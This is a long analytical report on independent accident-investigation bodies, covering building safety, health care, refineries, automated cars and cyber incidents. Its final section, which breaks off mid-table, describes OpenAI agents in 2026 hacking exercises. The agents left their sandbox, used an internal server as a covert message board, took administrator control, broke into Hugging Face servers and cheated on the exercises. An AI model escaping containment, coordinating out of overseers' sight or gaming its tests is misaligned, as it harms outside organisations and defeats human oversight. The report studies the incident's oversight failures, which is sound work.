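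Separation also duplicates work. Two teams need the same site, samples and witnesses, and a company may have to answer questions from both. But a permanent branch costs little compared with a public inquiry. Jenkin and Raynsford give the rail branch's budget for 2020–21 as £5 million. In 2020 it received 457 notifications, started 14 investigations and published 16. The £170 million that Britain spent on the Grenfell inquiry would have funded the rail branch for 34 years at that rate. However, the rail branch has never had to investigate anything as large as Grenfell, and a building branch would need extra money if it did.

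An investigation body can use most of the regulator's knowledge without giving the regulator control. Under its party system, the NTSB uses the FAA's specialists for fact-finding but not for analysis. So the two organisations can share the facts, but the investigation body should do the analysis and draw the conclusions on its own.

#### The exchange in Parliament

The Grenfell inquiry published the submission but didn't adopt its proposal. Jenkin complained about this in the Commons debate *Grenfell Tower Inquiry* (2024), three months after the final report. He thought the inquiry's terms had been too wide and its material had overwhelmed it. As an example of the resulting gap, he cited its recommendation that the London Fire Brigade improve how it learns from earlier incidents, which left the brigade to check its own progress even though the inquiry had severely criticised it.

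Kevin Hollinrake, another Conservative MP, then raised the main alternative. He asked Jenkin whether incidents should also be investigated by the single construction regulator that the inquiry had called for after finding regulation too fragmented. Jenkin said no. He argued that a regulator is part of the safety system and can make mistakes like any other participant, so a body that "stands above the system" has to be able to examine the regulator.

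Under Hollinrake's alternative, a single regulator would hold the records on buildings, products and professions, and an investigator inside it would have all of them from the first day. The causes of the Grenfell fire involved all three. But an investigator outside the regulator can have the same records if the law gives it access, as the EU's aviation regulation does. A merger would remove the boundaries between the old regulators, but it would also leave the new one with more of its own decisions to defend.

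The body above the system that Jenkin imagined could also have conflicts of interest. He wanted the branch to look constantly for risks and to tell the minister when nobody had acted on them. A body with that job would share responsibility for the risks it missed. It might also have to investigate a fire that resembled one it had examined years before, and would then have a reason to defend its earlier report. Separation reduces these conflicts but doesn't remove them, so an investigator also needs to publish its evidence and accept outside scrutiny.

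Several of his other claims overstated the model's strengths. He told MPs that such bodies issue "binding recommendations", but he wrote in his own submission that recipients may refuse if they give reasons. He said that air accident investigations rarely take more than a few months, but Annex 13 sets a target of a year. He also noted that there had been no public inquiry into a rail accident since Ladbroke Grove, and took this as a sign of public confidence. That is plausible, but Britain fitted automatic train-protection equipment across the network in the same period, and fewer disasters would also lead to fewer demands for inquiries.

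#### Independent of whom?

The proposed branch would sit inside the housing ministry, which is also responsible for building regulations. The Grenfell inquiry blamed that ministry's predecessor for years of inaction. Designing Buildings' *Grenfell investigation files passed to CPS* (2026) reports that the police files now with prosecutors cover 54 individuals and 20 organisations, including the ministry. An investigator separate from the regulator but attached to this ministry would have been badly placed to examine the most important systemic causes of Grenfell.

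Jenkin and Raynsford's plan left the branch inside the ministry, but partly protected its independence. The minister would appoint the branch's chair and non-executive board members, who would then appoint the chief investigator, and a Commons committee would scrutinise the senior appointments and the annual reports. Jenkin and Raynsford also reported that experts consulted on England's health investigator would have had more confidence in a body accountable to Parliament. The rail and air branches have the same weakness in theory, though their investigators decide what to conclude. Being inside the ministry matters more in construction, because the ministry writes the guidance that an investigator might have to criticise.

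Such a branch would be more useful if a wider range of incidents could trigger an investigation. The bill then before Parliament defined a major incident as one that killed or seriously injured a significant number of people. Jenkin and Raynsford pointed out that 213 people died in house and flat fires in England in 2016–17, only three of them in purpose-built flats of more than ten storeys and 195 in houses, bungalows, converted flats or low blocks. These deaths mostly occur one or two at a time, so a trigger designed for disasters would exclude the fires that kill most people. The branch couldn't investigate every such fire in depth, but it could pick out recurring faults, so Jenkin and Raynsford wanted it to have discretion over which cases it took.

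### What the British government has decided

The Grenfell inquiry's first recommendation was to bring regulation of the construction industry under one regulator. It listed 12 functions for this body, from regulating products and overseeing building control to accrediting fire risk assessors. The list did not include investigating serious incidents, so the inquiry left open who should investigate the next major failure.

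The government replied on February 26, 2025, accepting 10 of the 12 functions. It refused to let the new regulator test and certify products because that would create a conflict of interest. CIAT (2025), the institute for architectural technologists, reported that the government also promised to go further than the inquiry by consulting on how to strengthen investigations of serious incidents. The options would include a standalone organisation to provide "an additional point of insight, evidence and challenge".

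The government's reason for keeping product testing outside the regulator also applies to investigations. A regulator that approves a tower has an interest in defending its approval when the tower fails, just as a regulator that certifies a panel has an interest in defending the certificate.

The promised consultation has not taken place. *The Single Construction Regulator Prospectus*, published by the housing ministry (MHCLG) in December 2025, asked for views on the new system's outcomes, its digital services, the treatment of residents and the roles of government, regulator and industry. None of its questions was about who should investigate incidents. Respondents could have proposed a separate investigator under the question on roles, but the prospectus offered no official options for them to comment on.

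The consultation received 184 responses, and the government answered them on July 9, 2026. The answer settled several points about the regulator:

- It will take over the responsibilities of the Building Safety Regulator, which had left the HSE in January, and will oversee construction products.
- It will regulate and enforce but won't make policy, as Clyde & Co's *The Single Construction Regulator* (2026) explains, and the plan is to combine the existing regulators' powers rather than change them.
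- It needs an Act of Parliament, and should start work from 2028 if there is parliamentary time.

The details of its functions, and how they will fit together, have still to be finalised by the government, according to Benn, Metcalfe and Jinadu (2026) in *Talking Point*. Respondents also warned that the regulator might get too close to the largest companies. According to Jinadu, a barrister, the government recorded this concern without answering it. An outside investigator would be one of the few ways to detect such closeness, since the regulator itself is unlikely to report it.

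The clearest official statement on investigations is the UK government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026), which still lists the promise to consult on a standalone organisation. The report covers the prospectus, the July response and the Building Safety Regulator's move among the steps taken so far, but records no consultation or decision on investigations. Ministers have therefore neither adopted nor rejected a standalone investigator. They could also let the idea lapse without missing a target, because the government will count the inquiry's recommendation as complete once it has set up the regulator and a more coherent regulatory system, and neither condition mentions an investigator.

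The risk of disruption is a reasonable argument for delaying the single regulator, but it applies much less to an investigator, which would start with new staff and wouldn't have to absorb any existing service. In December 2025 a House of Lords committee asked the government to delay the single regulator until the Building Safety Regulator was meeting its legal deadlines for decisions, according to Inside Housing's *Government presses on with plans for single construction regulator*. The Building Safety Regulator's chief inspector of buildings had told the committee that creating a new body would cause disruption.

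Now that the regulator has left the HSE, the HSE's board no longer governs it, which removes one of the conflicts that Jenkin and Raynsford described. In principle, the HSE could now investigate a building that the regulator had approved. But if the approval came before January 2026, the HSE would be examining a decision made under its own management.

### One board for many industries

A country that accepts the case for an independent body still has to decide whether construction needs its own. A specialist body would know the industry well, but large building failures are rare, so its staff might go years without a major case. A general board has steadier work and can share psychologists, data analysts and lawyers between inquiries, but its investigators may know too little about any one industry to challenge the companies in it.

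The Netherlands chose a general board after two disasters outside transport. A fireworks depot exploded in Enschede in 2000, and a café fire in Volendam killed 14 young people on New Year's Day 2001. The Dutch Safety Board began work in 2005, replacing a board that covered only transport. It now investigates accidents in aviation, shipping, industry, health care, construction and other areas, and mostly chooses its own cases. The law keeps its reports out of liability proceedings.

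The Dutch board investigated the partial collapse of an almost finished multi-storey car park at Eindhoven Airport on May 27, 2017. Nobody was hurt that Saturday evening, so the accident would have fallen outside the British bill's definition of a major incident. The Dutch board could investigate it because its mandate doesn't depend on the number of deaths.

The fault was in the floors. The builders had laid prefabricated concrete planks side by side and poured a second layer of concrete on top, with hollow plastic balls inside to save weight. The planks lay at right angles to the usual direction, which put the seams between them where the floor bent most. The planks stopped at each seam, so the pulling force on the underside of the floor had to cross the surface between the two layers, pass through steel bars in the poured layer, and cross back down into the next plank. The planks were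 too smooth for the layers to bond well enough, and on a hot day the sun-warmed top floor bent further and the layers separated.

Engineers working for the airport and for the builder had explained most of this within about four months. The Dutch board published its report in October 2018, and its main contribution was to examine why nobody had caught the weakness. The companies had divided up the design of the floor, and each concentrated on its own part. Turning the planks affected all of them, but no company took responsibility for checking the strength of the whole floor. The board regarded this as a problem across the Dutch construction industry, not just in this project, and wanted the industry to settle who is responsible for the safety of a complete structure.

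The systemic finding follows closely from the technical one. The floor failed at a weak joint between components, and the weakness went unnoticed because the design was divided among several companies. An inquiry limited to the technical cause would have led to checks on similar floors, which the Dutch authorities did order. But it would have given the industry no reason to change how it divides up a design, so weak joints in walls or roofs might still go unnoticed.

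The Eindhoven case also suggests that a general board doesn't need a permanent expert on concrete floors if it can obtain and assess other people's technical work. Relying on that work was relatively safe at Eindhoven because the airport and the builder had opposed interests, yet their engineers agreed on the main explanation. Where only one company understands the technology, the board would have to commission its own tests or hire specialists who don't depend on that company.

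Finland's Safety Investigation Authority deals with the problem by keeping a small permanent staff and appointing outside experts for each case. It investigates major accidents of every kind and belongs to the Ministry of Justice, so it doesn't answer to the ministries that regulate transport or buildings. Such an arrangement would avoid the difficulty with Jenkin's branch at little cost.

Sweden's general board wrote the most detailed of the Scandinavian rail reports, but when it investigated the hospital death, it never looked beyond one night on the ward. Investigative skill evidently transfers between industries to some extent, but knowledge of how each industry is organised does not. A general board therefore needs money to hire experts with that knowledge, and it is likely to do its worst work on the first accident of a new kind.

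Another drawback of a general board is that its investigations compete for attention. An air crash that treaty law requires it to investigate will take priority over a discretionary inquiry into a car park. A legislator can limit this by reserving staff for each field, but the board then loses some of the flexibility that justified making it general.

### England's health investigator

England has tried a specialist body in health care. After the inquiry into deaths and neglect at hospitals in Mid Staffordshire, a Commons committee chaired by Jenkin recommended an independent investigator in 2015. The new organisation started work in 2017, led by Conradi, but had no legal powers of its own. Parliament later provided them, and the organisation became the Health Services Safety Investigations Body in October 2023. It can enter premises and require people to give evidence, and the law restricts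 disclosure of what they tell it.

Less than two years later, ministers planned to abolish it. A review of patient safety organisations that the government published in July 2025 argued that hospitals were receiving too many recommendations from too many bodies. It proposed moving the investigator's functions into the Care Quality Commission, which registers, inspects and rates health care providers. The investigators would have formed a separate branch there. Supporters could argue that the move would reduce duplication and place investigations within a regulator that has the power to act on findings.

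Under the plan, investigators could still have examined both technical causes, such as a faulty monitor, and systemic ones, such as the management of a ward, but they would have lost their independence from the regulator. If the commission had recently rated that ward as safe, they would have been examining their own employer's judgement. This was a practical concern, because an earlier review had found serious failings in the commission's inspections in 2024. A nurse might also have hesitated to describe an unsafe shift to an organisation that could act against her hospital, even if the law kept her statement from the inspectors.

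The government dropped the plan in October 2026, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026), so the investigator keeps its separate status. That status does not resolve the complaint about too many recommendations. Investigators could issue fewer recommendations, estimate what each would cost, and check whether another body has already asked for the same thing. Hospitals could then concentrate on the changes most likely to prevent harm, and the investigator would remain free to criticise the regulator.

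## Have investigators examined how companies monitor their own systems?

Investigators have examined how companies monitor their own systems several times, because a company usually sees signs of trouble before outsiders do. They look at what the company recorded, who saw the records, and whether those people could stop the work. Their most detailed findings came from investigations of an explosion at a BP refinery, two fatal crashes involving automated driving, and the theft of government emails from Microsoft's servers. The investigators could issue subpoenas in all of these cases except Microsoft's, where they could only request information.

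### BP's refinery at Texas City

On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a fuel-processing unit after maintenance. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower without letting any out. An instrument showed the level falling while it was rising, and a separate high-level alarm failed to sound. The tower overflowed, relief valves opened, and the liquid poured into a drum whose stack vented into the open air. It shot out of the stack and formed a vapour cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. Fifteen contractors died in and around office trailers that BP had placed as close as 121 feet to the drum, and the explosions and fires injured another 180 people.

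The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) sent investigators the next morning. The Clean Air Act gives it a mandate close to the NTSB's, to determine the "cause or probable cause" of serious chemical releases, and allows it to enter premises, take testimony and issue subpoenas. The CSB reviewed more than 30,000 documents, conducted 370 interviews, tested the instruments and examined five years of computer records from earlier startups. It modeled its investigation on the Columbia board's, so it examined BP's management in London and the federal workplace safety regulator, OSHA, as well as the refinery.

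Investigators found that the valve for sending liquid from the tower to storage was closed when it should have been open. The refinery had started the unit despite earlier reports that the tower's level indicator and a pressure valve were faulty. The drum was too small for the liquid it received, and it had no connection to a flare, which would have burned the vapour off safely. BP's engineers had proposed adding one in 2002, but the company chose a cheaper option.

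BP already had much of the information that could have warned it. Most earlier startups had also produced high liquid levels in the tower, and the same stack had released flammable material in eight serious incidents. Neither BP nor Amoco, the previous owner, had investigated them. Managers judged safety largely by the refinery's rate of personal injuries, which was very low. That rate was probably accurate, but it was a poor measure of explosion risk because a refinery can prevent falls and cuts while its pressure equipment deteriorates.

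The CSB also found that staff signed off on safety requirements they had not met, and that some feared retaliation if they reported problems. Surveys and audits had identified serious weaknesses for years, and the refinery listed "Texas City kills someone" among its key risks for 2005. Meanwhile, BP had set targets to cut the budget by 25% in 1999 and by another 25% in 2005. The central training department had shrunk from 28 people to eight.

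No member of BP's board of directors was responsible for checking whether the company's programmes for preventing major accidents worked. Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the CSB, said that executives and directors either did not get the safety audits or failed to respond to them, according to Claims Journal (2007). A company can get audits to its directors by changing who receives its reports, but that does not help if directors read a warning and leave the budget unchanged.

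The regulator, OSHA, had also monitored the refinery poorly. It had inspected the site several times, mostly after deaths, without recognising the danger of a catastrophe. After the explosion, it found 301 wilful violations and fined BP $21 million, then the largest fine in OSHA's history.

In August 2005 the CSB urged BP's directors to commission an independent panel on safety at the company's five US refineries. BP agreed, and the panel, led by former Secretary of State James Baker, found serious problems at all of them. Claims Journal reported that BP created a board to oversee its US operations and a new system for informing its directors about refinery safety. By 2025 the CSB had closed 25 of its 26 recommendations from the case, according to AIHA's *On 20th Anniversary of Fatal Refinery Disaster, CSB Reflects on Lessons Learned* (2025). But in 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon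 rig, which was drilling a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 people. Drilling was a separate business from refining, so the disaster doesn't prove that the refinery reforms failed, but it suggests that they didn't change the whole company.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was crossing a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the system made a mistake.

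The car's sensors detected the woman, who was pushing a bicycle, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it switched, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it failed to predict that she would walk in front of the car. Uber had not designed the software to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks. The system detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact but held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to prevent false alarms from causing sudden stops. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving.

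The operator could still have braked, but she was looking down at her phone until about a second before the crash. Watching a machine that seldom makes mistakes is tedious, and people doing it tend to stop paying attention, a problem safety researchers call automation complacency. Uber had a camera facing her, and its managers could review the recordings to check whether operators were watching the road, but they rarely did. The company had also stopped putting a second person in its test cars the previous autumn, so nobody else could notice that she was distracted.

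Arizona had invited companies to test automated cars on its roads and imposed few requirements on them. It did not require Uber to apply for permission with a plan for managing the risks, so state officials had no occasion to ask how the company supervised its operators.

The NTSB's party system gave investigators access to Uber's engineers, and the company said it had provided complete information about its technology. The access mattered because an outsider could hardly have reconstructed the software's changing classifications from the damaged car. The Board could have subpoenaed the data, but its staff would still have needed help interpreting it from someone who knew the software.

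The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight and the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs. The probable cause statement does not mention the software's error. The Board may have reasoned that developers test software because they expect errors, so the decisive failure was in the arrangement for catching them. But by that reasoning it could also have ranked Uber's failures above the operator's, because Uber designed the arrangement.

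Uber suspended its road tests for nine months after the crash. When it resumed them, it put two people in each car, monitored them more closely and left the Volvo's emergency braking on. It sold the business in 2020. The Board recommended that Uber adopt a full safety management system and that Arizona require developers to apply before testing. In a letter to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, the NTSB (2019) said that safety risk management requirements were needed for all such tests on public roads. The criminal case had a much narrower result, with prosecutors deciding that Uber was not criminally liable and the operator pleading guilty to endangerment in 2023.

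### Tesla's Autopilot in Mountain View

Five days after the Tempe crash, a Tesla Model X hit a concrete barrier on a highway in Mountain View, California, killing its 38-year-old driver. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) reports that Autopilot, Tesla's system for steering and controlling speed, was in use. The system was designed to assist a driver who remained responsible for watching the road.

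As the car approached a fork in the highway, Autopilot followed worn lane markings and steered into the area between the two routes. It no longer detected a vehicle ahead, so it accelerated from about 62 to 71 miles an hour. It neither braked nor warned the driver. The crash cushion in front of the barrier could have softened the impact, but another crash had flattened it 11 days earlier and the state hadn't repaired it.

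Investigators combined the car's logs with data from the driver's phone, where a game had been active. Tesla lost its party status in this investigation after publishing its own account of the crash. It could no longer take part in the fact-finding, but it still had to comply with the Board's legal demands for information, so the investigation depended less on Tesla's goodwill than the Tempe investigation had on Uber's.

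The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was a combination of Autopilot's limitations and the driver's distraction and overreliance on the system. It also faulted Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver, according to The Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says*. Autopilot measured the turning force of his hands on the steering wheel to estimate whether he was engaged. A driver can rest a hand on the wheel while looking at a phone, so this measurement could not reliably show where he was looking. The driver had told relatives that the car had made the same error at the same place before, and he had corrected it in time.

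The Board had already raised this weakness in 2017, after a fatal Autopilot crash in Florida, when it asked Tesla and other carmakers with similar systems to monitor drivers better and to restrict where people could use the systems. Fortune (2019) reported that by September 2019 the recommendation had an acceptable status for the other companies, but Tesla had never responded. When the Board finished the Mountain View investigation in February 2020, Tesla had gone 882 days without a formal reply, according to Duffy (2020).

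In December 2023, after an NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen their warnings to inattentive drivers. The recall came more than six years after the Board's first recommendation. The Board had correctly identified a problem with company monitoring, but it could not require Tesla to respond, whereas NHTSA can order a company to fix a defect.

### Microsoft's email service

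In May and June 2023, hackers working for the Chinese government read emails at 22 organisations. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was among hundreds of individual targets, Claims Journal (2024) reported. The hackers had a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. When someone logs in, an email service issues a token, a short piece of data signed with a secret key. The service then trusts any token with a valid signature, so anyone with the key can forge tokens without knowing a password. This key was meant for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let forged tokens open government and business accounts too.

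The State Department noticed the intrusion on June 15 and told Microsoft, according to Global Relay's *CSRB says Microsoft security culture ‘inadequate’ after US government systems breached*. The department's security staff had written an alert for unusual access to mailboxes, using detailed logs that came only with a more expensive Microsoft subscription. Customers without those logs had little chance of detecting the same activity.

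The Department of Homeland Security gave the case to its Cyber Safety Review Board, a part-time panel of officials and private security experts created on President Biden's orders in 2021. The board could not subpoena documents or compel testimony, and Congress had not acted on the department's request for that power. Even so, the board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is one of the harshest official assessments of a technology company. Schneier (2024), in *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*, quotes its conclusion that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture "requires an overhaul".

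To reach this judgement, the board questioned Microsoft, which cooperated, and heard from the State Department and other victims about what they had seen. It compared Microsoft with competing cloud companies, which explained how they protected their own keys. It also compared Microsoft's public statements with what the company told it in private.

The most damaging facts came from Microsoft's answers. The company had changed its consumer keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped changing them after the process contributed to a major outage. It had no automatic alert for old keys still in use, so the 2016 key still worked in 2023. Competitors had controls that Microsoft lacked, such as automatic key changes, so the board could show that better protection was practical.

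Finally, the board considered Microsoft's candour. In September 2023 Microsoft said publicly that the stolen key had probably come from a crash report, a file that a computer saves when a program fails. It later told the board that it had found no crash report containing the key, but it corrected the public explanation only in March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it. The board gave this delay as one of its reasons for judging the company's culture inadequate.

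Nobody has established how the hackers obtained the key. The cyber board therefore criticised the organisation without a complete technical cause, the reverse of what NIST has done so far at Champlain Towers. Its criticism is still sound where it doesn't depend on how the hackers got the key. Regular replacement would have made the key useless by 2023, no matter how it left Microsoft, and the company failed to detect its use. The broader claim that Microsoft's corporate culture put too little weight on security investment and risk management is harder to test, because the board saw only what the company and other witnesses chose to provide.

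If Microsoft had refused to take part, the board could still have reported that a customer detected the intrusion first and that competitors had stronger controls. It probably couldn't have learned why Microsoft stopped replacing keys, or that the explanation about the crash report lacked evidence. Microsoft had good reasons to help, since the federal government was a major customer and several federal departments were victims. A company that sold little to the government might not have cooperated.

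Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a House committee in June 2024 that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report. Microsoft had already promised to put security ahead of other work and to tie part of senior executives' pay to it. It also gave customers on cheaper subscriptions more detailed logs. These were substantial commitments given that the board had no authority to demand them, though Microsoft was also under pressure from Congress and from a second intrusion, this one Russian, into its corporate email.

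### Cars and a research vessel in 2026

In March 2026 the NTSB completed its inquiry into two crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free highway driving system. Ford cars using it hit stationary vehicles in San Antonio and Philadelphia in early 2024, killing three people. Neither the driver nor the system braked or steered away in either crash, according to Skores (2026), in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*. One driver was probably looking at the navigation screen, and the other was drunk and using a phone. Ford's driver monitoring was meant to catch inattention, but it let drivers glance away from the road without a warning.

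This resembles the Tesla finding, but the Board also examined how well manufacturers monitor their cars once customers are using them. In a letter to the transportation secretary, the NTSB (2026) listed as a safety issue that manufacturers are not adequately aware of the crashes they must report to NHTSA. No federal rule requires driver-assistance systems to record data in a crash, so a manufacturer may not know that its system was driving, and NHTSA receives an incomplete count. The NTSB called for mandatory crash recording, automatic notification and better driver monitoring. Ford replied that the investigation had found no defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise, and promised to consider the recommendations seriously. Ford's reply is compatible with the Board's criticism, because a system can work as designed even if its design allows drivers to be too inattentive.

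A third finding concerns a federal agency rather than a company. On August 10, 2024, a 45-foot recreational boat on Lake Erie ran over and destroyed an uncrewed research vessel belonging to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). Only about a foot of the vessel's hull showed above the water. The boat's operator had minor injuries. *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* (Schuler, 2026) explains that the vessel was holding its position automatically, returning to set points whenever it drifted outside a 150-foot radius. It could not assess nearby traffic or decide to move out of the way.

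In October 2026 the NTSB found that a remote pilot's monitoring of an uncrewed surface vessel was passive and insufficient for an area that recreational boats often use. The pilot was watching from home, but the vessel's navigation cameras and video recording were off, according to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety*. In effect the vessel had no lookout, although the pilot was assigned to monitor it.

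The Board asked NOAA to match remote monitoring to each vessel's actual autonomy, operating mode and location. This is more useful than a general call for human supervision, because a vessel that can avoid traffic by itself may need only occasional checks, while one that can't needs someone who can see the boats around it and act in time. The Board also asked the Coast Guard for national standards. Swanson (2026) reports in *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults ‘Uncrewed Vessel’ Watchstanding* that the Coast Guard had drafted one policy on such vessels in 2020 and had another in draft from 2021, but had published neither.

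The NTSB is also investigating Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. On January 12, 2026, one of its cars stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, and sent a remote employee in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals. The employee wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Nobody was hurt. The preliminary account doesn't explain the employee's mistake, so it is too early to blame Waymo's supervision or training.

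Waymo updated its software in late 2025 to stop its cars from improperly passing school buses. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported that the local school district recorded at least four more violations after the update, and that Waymo refused the district's request to suspend service while school buses were running. NHTSA later began to examine whether the update had worked, since most of the known incidents came after it, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The NTSB's final report could examine how Waymo checked the update and who could have suspended the service.

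### The powers behind the findings

In each completed case, investigators needed evidence from well before the accident, and often from places far from the site. At Texas City, access to the damaged tower alone would have led them to the valve and the instruments, but not to the budget cuts or to what the directors knew. The power to demand a company's records and question its staff therefore matters more for findings about oversight than the power to enter the site.

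| Case | Main evidence about monitoring | How investigators could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Texas City | Records of earlier startups, audits, budgets and staff interviews | Entry, subpoenas and sworn testimony |
| Tempe | Sensor data, video of the operator and Uber's supervision practices | Uber's help under the party system, with subpoenas available |
| Mountain View | Car logs, phone data and Autopilot's measurements of steering force | Legal demands, after Tesla lost party status |
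| Microsoft | The company's answers, victims' accounts and competitors' practices | Voluntary cooperation only |
| Lake Erie | The vessel's operating mode and the remote pilot's monitoring | The NTSB's usual powers over records and witnesses |

The effect of the subpoena power is hard to measure because a company that knows it will lose in court has little reason to refuse a request, even if investigators never issue a subpoena. The Microsoft case shows that investigators can sometimes do without the power, but it is only one case, and the company was unusually motivated to cooperate. The cyber board also passed over a harder case, the SolarWinds intrusion, in which Russian hackers entered federal networks through a company's software updates. Biden's order directed the board to begin with that intrusion, but it instead reviewed a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software.

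Even with strong subpoena power, investigators can't obtain records that nobody made. BP's control system had stored data from earlier startups, and Uber's car had recorded both the road and the operator. But no federal rule required Ford's cars to record crash data, NOAA's cameras were off, and many of Microsoft's customers lacked the logs that exposed the hackers. Investigation bodies normally get involved after the event, so someone else, usually the regulator, has to require the records beforehand. The NTSB has tried to bring this about through its recommendations on crash recording.

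The investigators also needed people who could interpret what they obtained. The CSB brought in specialists in explosions, instruments and human factors, and Uber's engineers helped the NTSB interpret Uber's software. The cyber board's members included technical experts, but some worked for Microsoft's competitors. Competitors know good practice but may gain from a critical report, so a body that relies on them needs firm rules on who may take part.

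### What became of the chemical and cyber boards

The CSB still exists, but President Trump has repeatedly tried to end its funding. The White House argues that the CSB duplicates the work of OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency. Jordan Barab, a former OSHA official, told WTOP News (*Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia’s chemical disasters*, 2026) that those agencies mainly determine whether a company broke existing rules, while the CSB can examine causes that no rule covers. At Texas City, the CSB also criticised OSHA's inspections, which OSHA would have been unlikely to do itself.

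The CSB has about $14 million a year and fewer than 50 employees. On May 26, 2026, a disaster at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, killed 11 people, and the board opened an investigation within a day. Days later, a House committee was considering cutting the board's budget from $14.4 million to about $8.2 million, according to Chemical Processing's *Congress Considers Drastic Budget Cuts to Chemical Safety Board*. The committee then approved $14 million for fiscal 2027, according to KIRO 7's *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board at risk of losing funding* (2026), but both chambers and the president still had to agree. A stopgap law has funded federal agencies since then, but it expires on December 11, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026).

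Common Dreams' *‘Profits Over Safety’* reported that Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, who represents Longview in Congress, said at the end of May that the board also had three vacancies. The law provides for five members. A president who can't persuade Congress to abolish such a body can still weaken it by leaving seats empty.

The cyber board had much less protection. On January 20, 2025, the first day of Trump's second term, the acting homeland security secretary dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, including this board. The board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign that had penetrated American telephone companies, and it appears to have published no review since. Bills in Congress would create a new board for cyber and AI incidents. A board established by statute would be harder to close than one a president created by order, but like the CSB,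 it would still need Congress to fund it every year.

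## Who investigated the AI agent incidents of 2026?

The United States had no standing body for AI safety investigations in 2026, when AI agents (AI systems that use tools to take a series of actions to complete a task) began breaking into other organisations' computers. The closest equivalent, the Cyber Safety Review Board, had lost all its members in January 2025. So the company that ran the agents wrote the first full account of the most serious incident, and gave three outside researchers access on negotiated terms. Enforcement agencies have since begun using their stronger powers to investigate whether anyone broke the law.

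That incident happened in July, while OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing agents on hacking exercises. Agents left their isolated test environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part, mostly in an attempt to cheat on the exercises.

### Warnings before the break-in

OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on August 26, is the main public source on what the company knew and when. The first sign came in May, when agents in training began leaving notes for one another on an internal server that supplied them with software. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent doing this and also saw agents using the internet, which they should not have been able to access.

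On June 27 a security tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to a run of ExploitGym, the set of hacking exercises. They found that agents were using the software server as an improvised message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

The agents kept using the server so heavily that it became unavailable late on July 4. A new alert the next day led to a security review, which found that someone had gained administrator control of the server. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, built a replacement and blocked the weaknesses it had found. It resumed the hacking exercises on July 7.

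Agents reached the public internet again within about a day. They first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's servers early on July 11, and OpenAI's next alert came more than eight days later, on July 19. By then, Hugging Face had discovered the intrusion, cut off access and disclosed the intrusion publicly on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 20, OpenAI found evidence that its agents might be responsible, and it said so publicly the next day.

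The repairs in early July dealt with the "widget that broke", to use the Columbia board's phrase. OpenAI's staff closed particular holes in the server, but the agents kept looking and soon found others.

How the warnings were passed on may matter more. Responders identified the message board on June 27, but OpenAI writes that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about it or how significant the agents' communication was. The company therefore had the information before it restarted the exercises, but the people who most needed it had apparently not received it. NASA's managers were in a similar position before the loss of Columbia.

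### What OpenAI explained and what it left out

OpenAI published a report with a detailed technical explanation 36 days after disclosing the incident, far sooner than most statutory investigators finish. Many test workloads shared one set of credentials, and supporting services offered a way around the network's boundary. OpenAI was monitoring the written reasoning of its internal coding agents, but had put much less effort into doing the same for research workloads. Of the 898 exercises, the 198 that no model had ever solved made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating.

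OpenAI plans to have its monitors notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and page them at any hour for the most severe alerts. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the work. It is also writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may pause an activity or approve restarting it.

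OpenAI had to clarify who may stop a test, so it probably had no clear rule before. It doesn't present this as a finding, though, and it gives little detail about the three most important decision points.

| Decision point | What OpenAI discloses | What remains unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Late May: a team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet | That the team saw it | Whom the team told, and whether anyone considered stopping the training |
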